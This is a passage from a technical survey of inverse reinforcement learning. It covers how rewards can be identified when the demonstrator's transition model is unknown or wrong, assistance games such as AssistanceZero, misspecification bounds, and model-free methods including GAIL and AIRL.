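The proof does not require the transition model to be true. The model enters only through the average E[v(s')], and the terms cancel whichever model is used to compute it. For any transition model T, the reward log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')], with the average taken under T, makes a demonstrator who believes T behave exactly as observed. Every possible belief about the transitions therefore has rewards that fit the choices, so the choices alone cannot rule out any belief. In the hall example, the person may want to reach the garden but be mistaken about which door leads there.

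The argument has five premises:

- The learner knows how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, and has no other data.
- The demonstrator may believe any transition model.
- The learner does not know the reward.
- The reward may give any number to any state and action.
- All the choices come from one environment.

If the outcomes of actions are recorded, the learner has data besides choices. Cao and colleagues point out that a soft demonstrator keeps trying every action, so if every state remains reachable, the observed frequencies of outcomes converge on the real transition probabilities. The learner can then assume that the demonstrator believes these probabilities, instead of allowing it any beliefs, but the 25 free values in the grid remain.

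Using tasks with known rewards, as the Lunar Lander study does, drops the assumption that the reward is unknown. If the form of the belief is unrestricted, T has 2,400 free numbers in the grid, 24 for each of the 100 combinations of state and action, and each task supplies 75. With fewer than 32 tasks, the learner cannot determine T, even if it sees unlimited demonstrations of each. Restricting the form of the belief, as Reddy and colleagues' action intent prior does, reduces the number of tasks needed.

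Limiting the reward to a short list of features drops the assumption that it can take any form. If the reward in the hall can depend only on the destination, a liking for the left door can no longer explain the choice, but the person could still be confused and want the garden. Restricting the reward rules out a belief only when no permitted reward would explain the choices of someone who held that belief.

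If the learner observes the person in several environments, it no longer needs the last premise. Suppose that after the builder's work the person takes each door half the time. If x is the person's liking for the left door and y is the discounted advantage of the kitchen, then x + y = 1 before the change and x − y = 0 after it, so each is 0.5. This calculation assumes that the person knows about the change. A person who doesn't know will keep taking the left door 73% of the time, and the learner will wrongly conclude that only the door matters.

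### The same reward in several environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate harmless ambiguity about rewards from ambiguity that more experiments can remove. The harmless kind, representational unidentifiability, arises because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, never changes an optimal agent's choices. The other kind, experimental unidentifiability, arises because behaviour in one environment does not reveal every difference between rewards. In one of their mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may also value another square, y, a little, but its path in this maze does not show whether it does. In a maze with different walls, the agent goes to y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven, which shows that it values y too.

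Their main theorem concerns an experimenter who can set every transition probability and an agent that acts optimally for a reward that depends only on the state. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its state or switch to the partner state, which shows which of the two is worth more. The experimenter then pairs up the preferred states and repeats the test until only the best state is left, and finds the worst state in the same way. In every other state, the experimenter offers a choice between staying and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. This places each state on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

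The procedure runs on all the states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the required accuracy. About two dozen environments are enough for 100 states and an accuracy of one part in a thousand. However, the agent must know the odds of every gamble, and Amin and Singh themselves call such an experimenter unrealistic.

They therefore also study an experimenter who can only choose from a fixed set of environments. A greedy rule picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of the remaining possible rewards. It does nearly as well as the best possible strategy, with only a logarithmic factor more experiments. In simulated ten-by-ten mazes, where the largest reward was 10, the best result from any single maze still had an error above 5 on some square.

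Cao and colleagues proved that, for soft choice, policies from two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant. The demonstrators must have the same reward, and the environments must be "value-distinguishing". In the first environment, adding w(s) − γE[w(s')] to the reward leaves the policy unchanged, for any function w. The second environment allows a similar addition, with its own discount, transition model and function w̃. A change to the reward leaves both policies unchanged only if the two additions are equal for every state and action. The pair is value-distinguishing if this can happen only when w or w̃ is constant. The reward that fits both policies, if one exists, is then unique up to a constant.

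The second outcome is useful because it shows that some assumption is false. But it won't reveal every false belief, because the person who never heard about the builder behaves exactly like someone who loves the left door.

Two demonstrators with different discount factors can form a value-distinguishing pair even if their environments follow the same physical rules. One demonstrator with a deadline can, in effect, do the same. It has less future to consider as the deadline approaches, and the resulting change in behaviour helps to separate immediate rewards from later ones. Cao and colleagues show that one environment can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant if the reward does not change over time and the learner knows the final payoff. For example, nine steps are enough in a five-by-five grid without random moves, if the demonstrator starts in a corner and stays put when it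 pushes against a wall.

### A test for identifiability, and a case that always fails

The definition of a value-distinguishing pair is hard to check directly, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned it into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action, they place the matrices I − γ₁P₁ and I − γ₂P₂ side by side, where P₁ and P₂ are that action's transition matrices in the two environments, and then stack the results for all the actions. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. In all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was the required 35. Two versions of a 100-square grid also passed, although they differed only in how often moves went astray.

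Many realistic problems fail the test however many demonstrators the learner observes. Rolland and colleagues proved this for any environment with an exogenous variable, one that changes according to its own past alone, such as the weather. A farmer may love sunshine or be indifferent to it, but no action brings sunshine, so a reward for sunshine itself never affects the farmer's choices. The ambiguity is harmless as long as nobody can control the variable. A learner that could change the weather would need to know whether the farmer likes sunshine, which the farmer's behaviour never showed.

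A learner can transfer to a new environment without identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward consistent with the observed demonstrators will produce optimal behaviour in a new environment if and only if a demonstrator there would reveal nothing more about the reward. They tested this in a 400-state grid with wind. The reward was never identifiable, but after observing four demonstrators with different wind patterns, the learner could plan optimally for any other pattern. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward, but behaviour in two environments was enough to predict the firm's choices in a third with much more volatile productivity. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of sales, capital stock and investment, it became exactly identifiable.

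Errors in estimated transition models make the rank test unreliable, because random errors can make dependent rows of a matrix look independent. A learner could then conclude that a reward is identifiable when it is not. In the farmer's case, sampling error would make ploughing appear to affect the weather slightly. Rolland and colleagues give a safer test, which requires the second smallest singular value of the stacked matrix to exceed ε√(2k) times the larger discount, where k is the number of actions and each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the truth. With four actions and a discount of 0.9, that threshold is about 2.5ε. The number of samples needed to reach a given ε grows as 1/ε².

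### Choosing which environment to observe

Demonstrations are often hard to obtain, while changing an environment can be easy. A robotics laboratory can alter an object's weight or friction in moments but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose which of a fixed set of dynamics the expert should face next. The expert follows soft choice, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

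The method measures how sensitive the expert's policy would be, under each available dynamics, to a small change in each direction of the reward. Where sensitivity is high, a few demonstrations can be enough to estimate that part of the reward accurately. Sensitivity depends on the unknown reward, so the learner first cycles through all the dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly chooses the dynamics under which demonstrations would be most informative about the directions it has learned least about.

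The guarantee concerns the value lost by planning with the learned reward instead of the true one. After the warm-up, the largest loss across the available dynamics falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many directions of the reward the dynamics can reveal, not on how many dynamics there are. Planning under dynamics outside the set has a further error, which comes from reward directions that none of the available dynamics test, and more demonstrations cannot reduce it.

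Villin and colleagues tested the method on random decision processes with 20 states, choosing among ten dynamics. Choosing carefully made no difference when all ten revealed the same information, but helped a good deal when they varied irregularly. After 100 demonstrations, the worst loss over 1,000 unseen dynamics was 0.136 for the full method, 0.196 for cycling through the ten and 0.244 for observing only one. A version without the warm-up did best, at 0.126, even though the guarantee depends on the warm-up. In a second test with 100 small mazes, that version needed only 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling did with 100.

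The learner often chose mazes in which walls cut off every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable squares are worth the same.

These are small simulated worlds in which both the learner and the expert know the transition probabilities exactly. Villin and colleagues extend the guarantee to imperfect experts, with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour. A demonstrator whose false beliefs lead to much worse behaviour would therefore weaken the guarantee considerably.

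### Acting on a partly identified reward

Sometimes no further environments are available, and the learner has to act on the data it already has. Most methods choose one reward from the feasible set, meaning all the rewards that fit the data, and treat it as the true one. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) instead proposes making the decision whose worst result over the whole set is least bad. The learner can also use the size of that worst result to judge whether its data are good enough for the purpose.

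The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. It finds the largest and smallest differences in value between the two policies under any feasible reward, and returns the midpoint. In one example, a simulated person, Alice, cares about three kinds of object on a road, and her true preference for the first policy over the second is 0.39. After one demonstration and five comparisons, the difference under feasible rewards ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returned 0.2, with a possible error of up to 0.82. Choosing an arbitrary feasible reward instead could have given an error of up to 1.64.

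The range runs from negative to positive, so the six pieces of feedback did not settle which policy Alice prefers. A method that returned a single reward would not have shown this. Lazzati and Metelli used exact transition models in the example, but they also prove that the algorithm works when it must estimate them by exploring, and that the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. However, to compute the feasible set from demonstrations, the learner needs to know what the demonstrator believed about the dynamics. If it uses the real dynamics and the demonstrator believed something else, the true reward may lie outside the set, and the worst-case bound no longer holds.

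### Preferences and irrationality

The results so far assume that the demonstrator chooses well, apart from some random variation or a known margin of error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can infer without that assumption. They model a person as a reward and a "planner" that turns the reward into a policy. The planner includes the person's biases, limited foresight and false beliefs, so it also includes what the person believes about the dynamics.

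In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the learner knows the environment and the person's entire policy. Even so, every reward fits, because a planner could ignore the reward and still produce the observed policy. Observing the person in more environments may not help, since the planner may be irrational in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the learner does, some reward that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible.

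A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They then describe three absurd explanations that are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour anyway.
- The person wants only to do whatever they in fact do at each moment, and the planner maximises immediate reward.
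- The person hates doing whatever they in fact do, and the planner minimises immediate reward.

The proof compares program lengths. Applying an explanation's planner to its reward generates the policy in one short step, and a few more short steps turn the policy into any of the three absurd explanations. Each absurd explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation. The correct explanation also has a counterpart of similar length, which reverses the sign of the reward and uses a planner that pursues the opposite of the reward it is given. Both produce the same behaviour, so simplicity barely distinguishes a person who wants something from one who wants its opposite and always fails to get it.

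Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is longer than the absurd ones. An acceptable explanation has to specify the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and even within one person over time.

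This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. Human behaviour is itself complicated, so showing that the acceptable explanation is complicated is not enough. If people have wants and a way of pursuing them, the shortest program that generates their behaviour may be one that represents both. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer, since they are built from the policy. In defence of the conjecture, the acceptable explanation also settles which acts are mistakes. For instance, it counts paying more because of an irrelevant number as a bias, but not paying more for better chocolate. These facts add length unless they can be derived simply from the behaviour, and nobody has found a way to do that.

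Another objection is that the same argument would show that simplicity fails in physics, where it works well. A physicist could explain the whole history of the universe with an empty starting state and a law that lists every event. The comparison is only partly convincing. A physicist who only wants to predict events can use any division between laws and starting conditions that gives the right predictions. A learner that predicts a person perfectly still needs the correct division between reward and planner, because it will pursue the reward and try to avoid the planner's mistakes. But a physicist who asks what would have happened from a different starting state also needs the correct division.

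The reversed explanation is the hardest to dismiss. A learner could exclude each of the three absurd explanations, but slight variations would replace them. The reversed explanation differs from the correct one by only a few symbols, and which is shorter can depend on the programming language, so length is a poor basis for deciding whether someone wants an outcome or dreads it.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. The paper calls these normative assumptions. Soft choice is one. It assumes that people more often choose the actions they value more, which rules out the reversed explanation. Tasks with known rewards also depend on a normative assumption. Researchers who show a player where to land a spacecraft can infer the player's beliefs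 from the crashes only if they assume that the player was trying to land.

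## Assuming the transition model, and what happens when it is wrong

The learner doesn't need to estimate the transition model if someone can specify it. The rules of chess give the result of every legal move, and a factory may have an accurate simulator of its robot arm. With a correct model, the learner can solve the soft Bellman equations for each candidate reward as exactly as its computer allows. It can also plan for situations that no demonstrator faced.

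Knowing the transition model also makes errors easier to trace. If a learner with the correct transition model predicts a demonstrator badly, the error must come from its reward or its account of how the demonstrator chooses. If the learner had to estimate the transition model, the error may also come from that estimate, and the learner may have distorted the reward to compensate. In the earlier example of the shortcut and the pit, the pit's inferred value depended heavily on the assumed failure rate.

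Steinhardt and Evans, in a series on value learning on the AI Alignment Forum, consider it reasonable to assume a known transition model when the data are recordings of an expert parking a car. The recordings contain the steering and braking, and a car simulator can supply the transitions. The assumption suits YouTube videos and history books less well, because they come with no transition model and don't separate states from actions.

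### Text generation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If we treat this as a decision process, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. This transition is deterministic and known, so there is nothing to estimate.

Chat assistants usually learn from people's judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward to comparisons between replies. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) points out that the conversations being compared differ only in the assistant's last message. Fitting the reward requires no transition model, for the reason given earlier for the Bradley-Terry formula. When the language model then generates new replies, the effect of each token on the text is known exactly. Unknown dynamics are therefore not a problem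 when learning rewards for single replies.

Knowing how tokens are appended helps only as far as the reward concerns the text itself. Someone who compares two replies about a medicine is partly guessing what would happen to a patient who followed them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) objects that this kind of feedback tends to neglect the later effects of individual decisions. A model of how tokens are appended does not help to predict those effects.

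The problem returns when agents act through tools and web pages. An agent writes the command to click "Confirm", but the website determines the next entry in the agent's record. The click may place an order, or do nothing because the product has sold out. People can compare two recorded sessions without a transition model, but to choose between untried clicks, the agent must predict what the website will do.

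### Assistance games

Ordinary IRL treats the learner as an observer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) puts the person and the machine in the same environment and scores both by the person's reward function, which only the person knows. A robot that sees someone drink coffee every morning should then learn to bring that person coffee, rather than to want coffee itself. Researchers now usually call problems with this setup assistance games.

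The transition model T(s'|s,a_H,a_R) gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which represents what the person wants. The person sees θ at the start, while the machine knows only how probable each value is. Both see the state and each other's actions, and both know T.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to solving a partially observable MDP, in which a single planner cannot see the whole state. Each hidden state combines a state of the world with a value of θ, so 100 world states and 20 possible values of θ give 2,000 hidden states. The machine can act optimally by tracking only the current world state and its belief about θ. The reduced problem is this small because θ is the only fact that one player knows and the other does not.

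In one example, a person makes two items and then a robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. A person working alone would make two paperclips. A robot running ordinary IRL would then conclude that paperclips are clearly better and make 90, for a total reward of 47.84. If the person instead makes one of each, to teach the robot that the two are worth about the same, the person earns 0.04 less from those two items, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total rises to 51.

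Even with known transitions, these games are generally too hard to solve exactly during an interaction. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class in which one action by the person is enough to reveal the goal. In their example, a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. The next block must go at the side for the first shape, but can go at the side or on top for the second. The person puts it at the side. An ordinary IRL robot treats this move as twice as probable under the first shape, so if it initially gave that shape a 20% probability, it raises this to only 33% and builds the wrong one. A robot that expects the person to communicate can infer that someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top.

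### AssistanceZero

Earlier studies of assistance games used small worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in the style of the video game Minecraft, where a player builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 locations, each of which holds one of ten block types, counting air. The goal specifies the block at every location, which gives about 10^400 possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block adds 1 to the reward, and each incorrect one subtracts 1.

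The AssistanceZero algorithm extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by searching ahead through possible moves. The search requires the reward and the next state, but the assistant knows neither the plan nor what the player will do next. A neural network therefore learns to predict, from the history of the game, the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house and the probability of each action the player might take. The network also suggests actions for the assistant and estimates future reward.

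At each step of the search, the algorithm picks an action for the assistant and samples one for the player from the network's prediction. It then computes the resulting state from the rules of the game and averages the reward over the possible plans that the network predicts. The simulator supplies the exact effect of placing a block, so the network doesn't have to learn it. The simulator also runs about 100 times as fast as Minecraft.

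The first baseline was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that learns by trial and error without searching ahead. Laidlaw and colleagues paired each assistant with a simulated player trained to imitate people. Alone, this player completed 71% of the house using 200 placements and removals. The best PPO assistant raised completion to 74% and reduced the player's placements and removals to 191, building 7% of the house itself. AssistanceZero raised completion to 80% and reduced the player's placements and removals to 158, building 27% of the house. Switching off its search after training made no difference, so extra computation during play does not explain its advantage.

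Two other baselines were trained in ways common for language models. One learned to predict the player's next action, much as code-completion tools do, and the other was further trained on the actions of an expert human assistant. A more capable simulated player needed 245 actions when working alone. These assistants reduced this only to 240 and 241, while AssistanceZero reduced it to 179. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test full RLHF, partly because it is hard to judge whether a step to the left is better than a step up.

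In a study, sixteen people did a practice round and then each built the same house four times, in varying orders: alone, with the further-trained baseline, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. They needed significantly fewer block placements and removals with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at an average of 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the baseline and 4.0 for the human expert. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When it had built some walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

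This is good evidence that a machine can infer a very complicated goal when it knows the rules. It also shows that knowing the rules is not enough, because simulated players that planned almost perfectly predicted real people's actions poorly, and the assistants trained with them performed worst.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose applying the same approach to chat. The actions would be the messages and the state would be the conversation so far, so the transition would still only append text. The user's next message would be the uncertain part, and a second language model would imitate the user to generate it.

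### When one player does not know the rules

If the machine does not know the transition rules, its hidden states must include the possible rules as well as the person's possible goals. With 20 goals and 50 candidate sets of rules, it must consider 1,000 combinations for each state of the world instead of 20. It may also have to try actions just to see what they do, which can leave the person worse off. AssistanceZero would have to predict where blocks end up as well as what the player wants, and errors could accumulate with each step of its search.

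The paperclip example shows what can happen when the person is wrong about the rules. If the person makes two paperclips, a robot that expects the person to teach will infer that θ is above about 0.55, because below that value the person would do better to make one of each. But suppose the person wrongly believes that the robot can make 100 items of one kind. With θ at 0.52, the person expects a total of 53.04 from making two paperclips and 51 from making one of each, and so makes two paperclips. The robot overestimates the preference and makes 90 paperclips, and the total is 47.84 instead of the expected 53.04. To avoid this error, the robot would have to infer the person's private belief about it together with θ, and choices alone may not separate the two.

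A learner that knows the transition model can use its influence on the environment to learn the reward. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) studies a learner whose partner knows the shared reward and chooses actions in response to the learner's policy. It shows that the learner can infer the reward efficiently when its policies have a significant effect on the transitions. By changing its policy, the learner changes the environment its partner faces, much as Amin and Singh's experimenter does. A partner who is wrong about the learner's policy would be responding to a different environment from the one it actually faces.

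### How a small error can change the reward

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what a learner with unlimited data can guarantee when its model of the demonstrator is wrong. They first require the learned reward to have exactly the same optimal policies as the true one. They prove that no learner can guarantee this if its transition model differs at all from the one behind the demonstrator's policy. A wrong discount factor also rules out the guarantee, unless actions have no effect on what happens next.

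The result for transitions covers any model in which behaviour depends on an action's average reward and not on how that reward is divided among the possible next states. Optimal choice and soft choice both qualify. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and lets the reward take any value and depend on the next state. Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct model would still lead to similar policies, but left the question open.

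*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this expectation fails in the worst case. It measures the distance between two rewards, which is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. If the transition model is wrong, however slightly, the learner cannot guarantee that the learned reward is less than 0.5 from the true one. The same is true if the discount is wrong, again unless actions make no difference.

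They explain the result with a slippery grid, in which choosing "right" moves the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward gives 1 for any of these rightward moves, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move to the right. Both reverse the signs for leftward moves and give 0 for moving straight up or down. Choosing "right" earns an average of 1 under either reward, because (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, so a demonstrator behaves identically under both. Without slipping, "right" earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second, and the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. A learner that wrongly assumes there is no slipping receives the same data in both cases, so it gives the same answer. Because the two rewards are 1 apart, that answer must be at least 0.5 from one of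 them.

Smaller errors in the transition model require more extreme rewards to have the same effect. Suppose an action leads to state A 90% of the time and to state B otherwise, but the learner assumes 89%. If the reward is 21 for reaching A and −179 for reaching B, the action's expected reward is 1 at the true rate and −1 at the assumed rate. If all rewards had to lie between −2 and 2, the two expected rewards could differ by at most 0.04. The theorem shows that a nearly correct model guarantees nothing by itself, but not that small errors usually cause large mistakes.

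Assuming the wrong discount causes a similar problem. Adding 90 to the reward for one step and subtracting 100 from the reward for the next makes no difference to an agent with a discount of 0.9, because the later loss counts for 90. With a discount of 0.95, the later loss counts for 95, so the two changes add up to a loss of 5. This matters in practice because estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. But Skalse and Abate proved that, with soft choice, the learned reward still ranks policies correctly despite any mistake about how consistently the demonstrator picks the better action.

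Restricting the possible rewards can remove the bad cases, provided the true reward is still allowed. Ruling out rewards that depend on the next state isn't enough, because the ambiguity described in the previous section, v(s) − γE[v(s')], would remain, and it also depends on the transition model.

### How much performance a mismatch can cost

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, measure the damage by how much reward the learner loses. Their expert acts under one transition model and their learner under another, as when a self-driving car learns from demonstrations in a car with different brakes. The learner knows its own transitions but not the expert's. Using maximum causal entropy IRL, it looks for a policy that visits each state as often as the expert did. They compare its performance with that of a learner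 whose expert acted under the learner's own transition model. The difference is at most

γ × R_max × d / (1 − γ)².

R_max is the largest absolute reward, and d is the largest sum of absolute differences between the two models' next-state probabilities for any single state and action. The bound assumes that rewards depend only on the state, that the expert acts optimally, that the two decision processes differ only in their transitions, and that some policy of the learner can match the expert's visits.

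If a model misplaces one percentage point of probability, d is 0.02. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount of 0.9, the loss is then at most 1.8, and total rewards can range from −10 to 10. With a discount of 0.99, the limit on the loss rises to 198, but total rewards can only range from −100 to 100, so the limit guarantees almost nothing.

Viano and colleagues give an example in which the loss does grow in proportion to d. An expert tries to reach a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, but 10% of the time it lands in a bad state, which gives −1 at every later step. The learner's actions never fail, but it deliberately goes to the bad state 10% of the time to match the expert's visits. With a discount of 0.9, it loses 1.8 of a possible 9. The general bound on the loss is 18 here, so it can be far above the actual loss.

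As a remedy, they also propose training the learner against an imaginary opponent that sometimes takes control and makes the worst available move. In this example, an opponent that takes control 10% of the time accounts for all the visits to the bad state, so the learner doesn't need to choose them. In grid worlds, ordinary IRL did worse as the mismatch grew, while the version with the opponent stayed closer to the best possible performance. When there was little mismatch, the version with the opponent sometimes did slightly worse than ordinary IRL.

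These results are compatible with those of Skalse and Abate. A learner that has inferred the wrong reward can still perform fairly well by visiting the same states as the expert. The wrong reward becomes more dangerous when the learner uses it to plan somewhere else.

### Good predictions and wrong preferences

A learner may not detect that its model is wrong, because it can check its predictions of actions but never observes preferences directly. Steinhardt and Evans argue that a misspecified model, one that leaves out the true explanation, can therefore predict behaviour well and still produce badly wrong estimates of preferences.

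In one of their examples, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that thinks the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A learner that understands the goal predicts all of them if it also knows exactly how the work leads to it. If it is slightly wrong about that connection and mispredicts two days, its accuracy falls to 98%, lower than the first learner's. But if someone offered to achieve the goal without the work, the first learner would turn down the offer on the person's behalf, because it thinks the person enjoys the work.

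Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that more detailed data would expose the mistake. For instance, the way a student studies may show that the student is preparing for an exam. They find this objection reasonable but not reassuring, because simpler models have sometimes predicted better than models of the underlying mechanism. Their example is language modelling, where models that treated text as a sequence of words had predicted the next word better than models based on grammatical structure. They suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward.

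One defence of assuming the transitions is that a learned transition model may be misspecified too. Because it is trained to predict, it can miss something rare but important. A model of driving that leaves out black ice will predict almost every journey correctly, but on an icy day a learner that uses it will mistake a careful driver for a timid one. Viano and colleagues add that a learner can estimate dynamics with only limited accuracy, so some mismatch always remains.

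Under their bound, a d of about 0.0022 is enough to keep the loss below 1% of the full range of total rewards when the discount is 0.9. That is roughly a tenth of a percentage point of misplaced probability. Estimating a 50% chance that precisely takes about 200,000 trials, and the requirement applies to every action in every state, including those that an expert avoids. A planner may also favor the states and actions where a learned model is wrong.

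Learning the transition model offers no guarantee, but more data will shrink a learned model's errors wherever the data reach and the model is flexible enough to fit them, while a wrong assumption stays wrong until somebody revises it. Viano and colleagues suggest combining their robust method with learned dynamics. A rough estimate of the expert's transitions is enough to set the strength of the imaginary opponent, which should take control with probability of about d/2.

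## Inferring rewards without an explicit transition model

IRL uses the transition model mainly to compute averages, such as the average value of the next state or the average amount of each feature that a policy accumulates. A learner that can act in the environment can instead estimate these averages from the outcomes it observes. If a robot pushes a cup 100 times and the cup tips over 12 times, the robot can average over those 100 outcomes without a formula for the probability of tipping. Researchers call these methods model-free.

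### Reweighting sampled trajectories

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from the maximum entropy idea that a trajectory becomes exponentially more probable as its reward rises. For a trajectory τ with total discounted reward R(τ), they set

P(τ) ∝ D(τ) U(τ) exp R(τ).

D(τ) is the product of the starting probability and all the transition probabilities along the trajectory. U(τ) is the product of the action probabilities under some baseline policy, such as a random one. To improve its guess at the reward, the learner needs the average of each feature under P, which seems to require D.

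The learner can use importance sampling to avoid computing D. It runs any policy π and weights each trajectory by U(τ)/π(τ) × exp R(τ), where π(τ) is the product of the action probabilities under π. D cancels because the sampled trajectories already reflect the environment's transition probabilities. Suppose the sampling policy is the baseline policy, so that U/π is 1, and the learner records two drives around a racetrack. One finishes and earns a reward of 1 under the current guess, and the other earns 0. Their weights are 2.72 and 1, so the learner estimates that 73% of drives finish. If 90% of the demonstrator's drives finish, the learner raises the reward for finishing and recomputes the weights.

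The cancellation does not remove a flaw that Gleave and Toyer describe in maximum entropy IRL. If the two drivers took the same actions and their outcomes differed only by luck, the formula would still raise the chance of finishing from 50% to 73%, which no policy could do.

Boularias and colleagues gave the learner ten demonstrations plus trajectories from a policy that chose actions uniformly at random. On a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, their model-free method and maximum entropy IRL with a learned transition model both found rewards close to the true one. However, maximum entropy IRL was given the possible next states and had to estimate only the success probability. In a 50-by-50 grid with random starting squares, its learned model was inaccurate and it missed the reward at the goal, while the model-free method found a reward similar to the true one with only ten extra trajectories.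 The researchers scored every learned reward by using the correct transition probabilities to turn it into a policy. This made the comparison of rewards fair, but it did not test whether a learner could act on those rewards without knowing the transition probabilities.

Structured classification-based IRL (SCIRL), which Edouard Klein and colleagues introduced in 2012, treats the demonstrated action as the correct label for each state. It scores an action by a weighted sum of the feature amounts that the demonstrator would accumulate after taking it, and adjusts the weights until the demonstrated actions score highest. The learner uses these weights as the reward weights and never has to solve a decision process. It can estimate what follows the demonstrator's own actions from the demonstrations, but it needs other recorded transitions to estimate what would follow the rest. Without them,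 SCIRL can assume that any other action only delays the demonstrator's choice by one step. This assumption is itself a crude transition model, and it is inaccurate where a wrong action does more than cause a delay, such as near a cliff.

Random sampling works poorly in long tasks. If success takes 20 correct choices between two actions, a random policy succeeds about once in a million attempts, and any success dominates the weighted average. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) therefore adapts the sampling policy. The learner fits a reward, improves its policy for that reward, collects new trajectories with that policy, and repeats. The method needs repeated access to the environment, whereas relative entropy IRL can use a single batch of trajectories. It also isn't entirely model-free, because its policy improvement step relies on simple linear models of the dynamics,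 which the learner refits around its current trajectories (Ho and Ermon, 2016, *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*).

### Training against a discriminator

Ho and Ermon's own method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), borrows from image generators that learn by trying to fool a classifier. It repeats three steps:

1. The learner runs its current policy in the environment and records the states and actions.
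2. A neural network called the discriminator trains on these records and the demonstrations. For each pair of state and action, it estimates the probability D that the pair came from the demonstrator.
3. The learner treats log(1 − D) as a cost and changes its policy slightly to reduce the total, which makes pairs that resemble the demonstrator's more frequent.

Ho and Ermon proved that maximum causal entropy IRL followed by reinforcement learning amounts to finding a policy that visits each state-action pair about as often as the demonstrator does, with later visits discounted. The penalty that the IRL step places on rewards determines how the similarity is measured. A learner that only needs the policy can therefore match the visit frequencies directly.

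"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On a humanoid body, GAIL matched the expert's performance with every amount of data tried, while a network trained only to copy the demonstrated actions never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Copying did better on one task, reaching for a target.

GAIL does not produce a usable reward, because its discriminator becomes uninformative when training succeeds. Let D be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator. If a pair makes up 30% of the demonstrator's steps and 10% of the learner's, the best estimate is 0.75. When the learner also reaches 30%, D falls to 0.5. By the end of training, D is 0.5 for every pair, and a constant reward makes every policy equally good. Earlier in training, D shows only where the learner currently differs from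 the demonstrator. For this reason, the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) declines to classify GAIL fully as IRL.

### A state reward and a shaping term

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that it keeps its information. Their method, AIRL, fixes the form

D = exp f / (exp f + π(a|s)),

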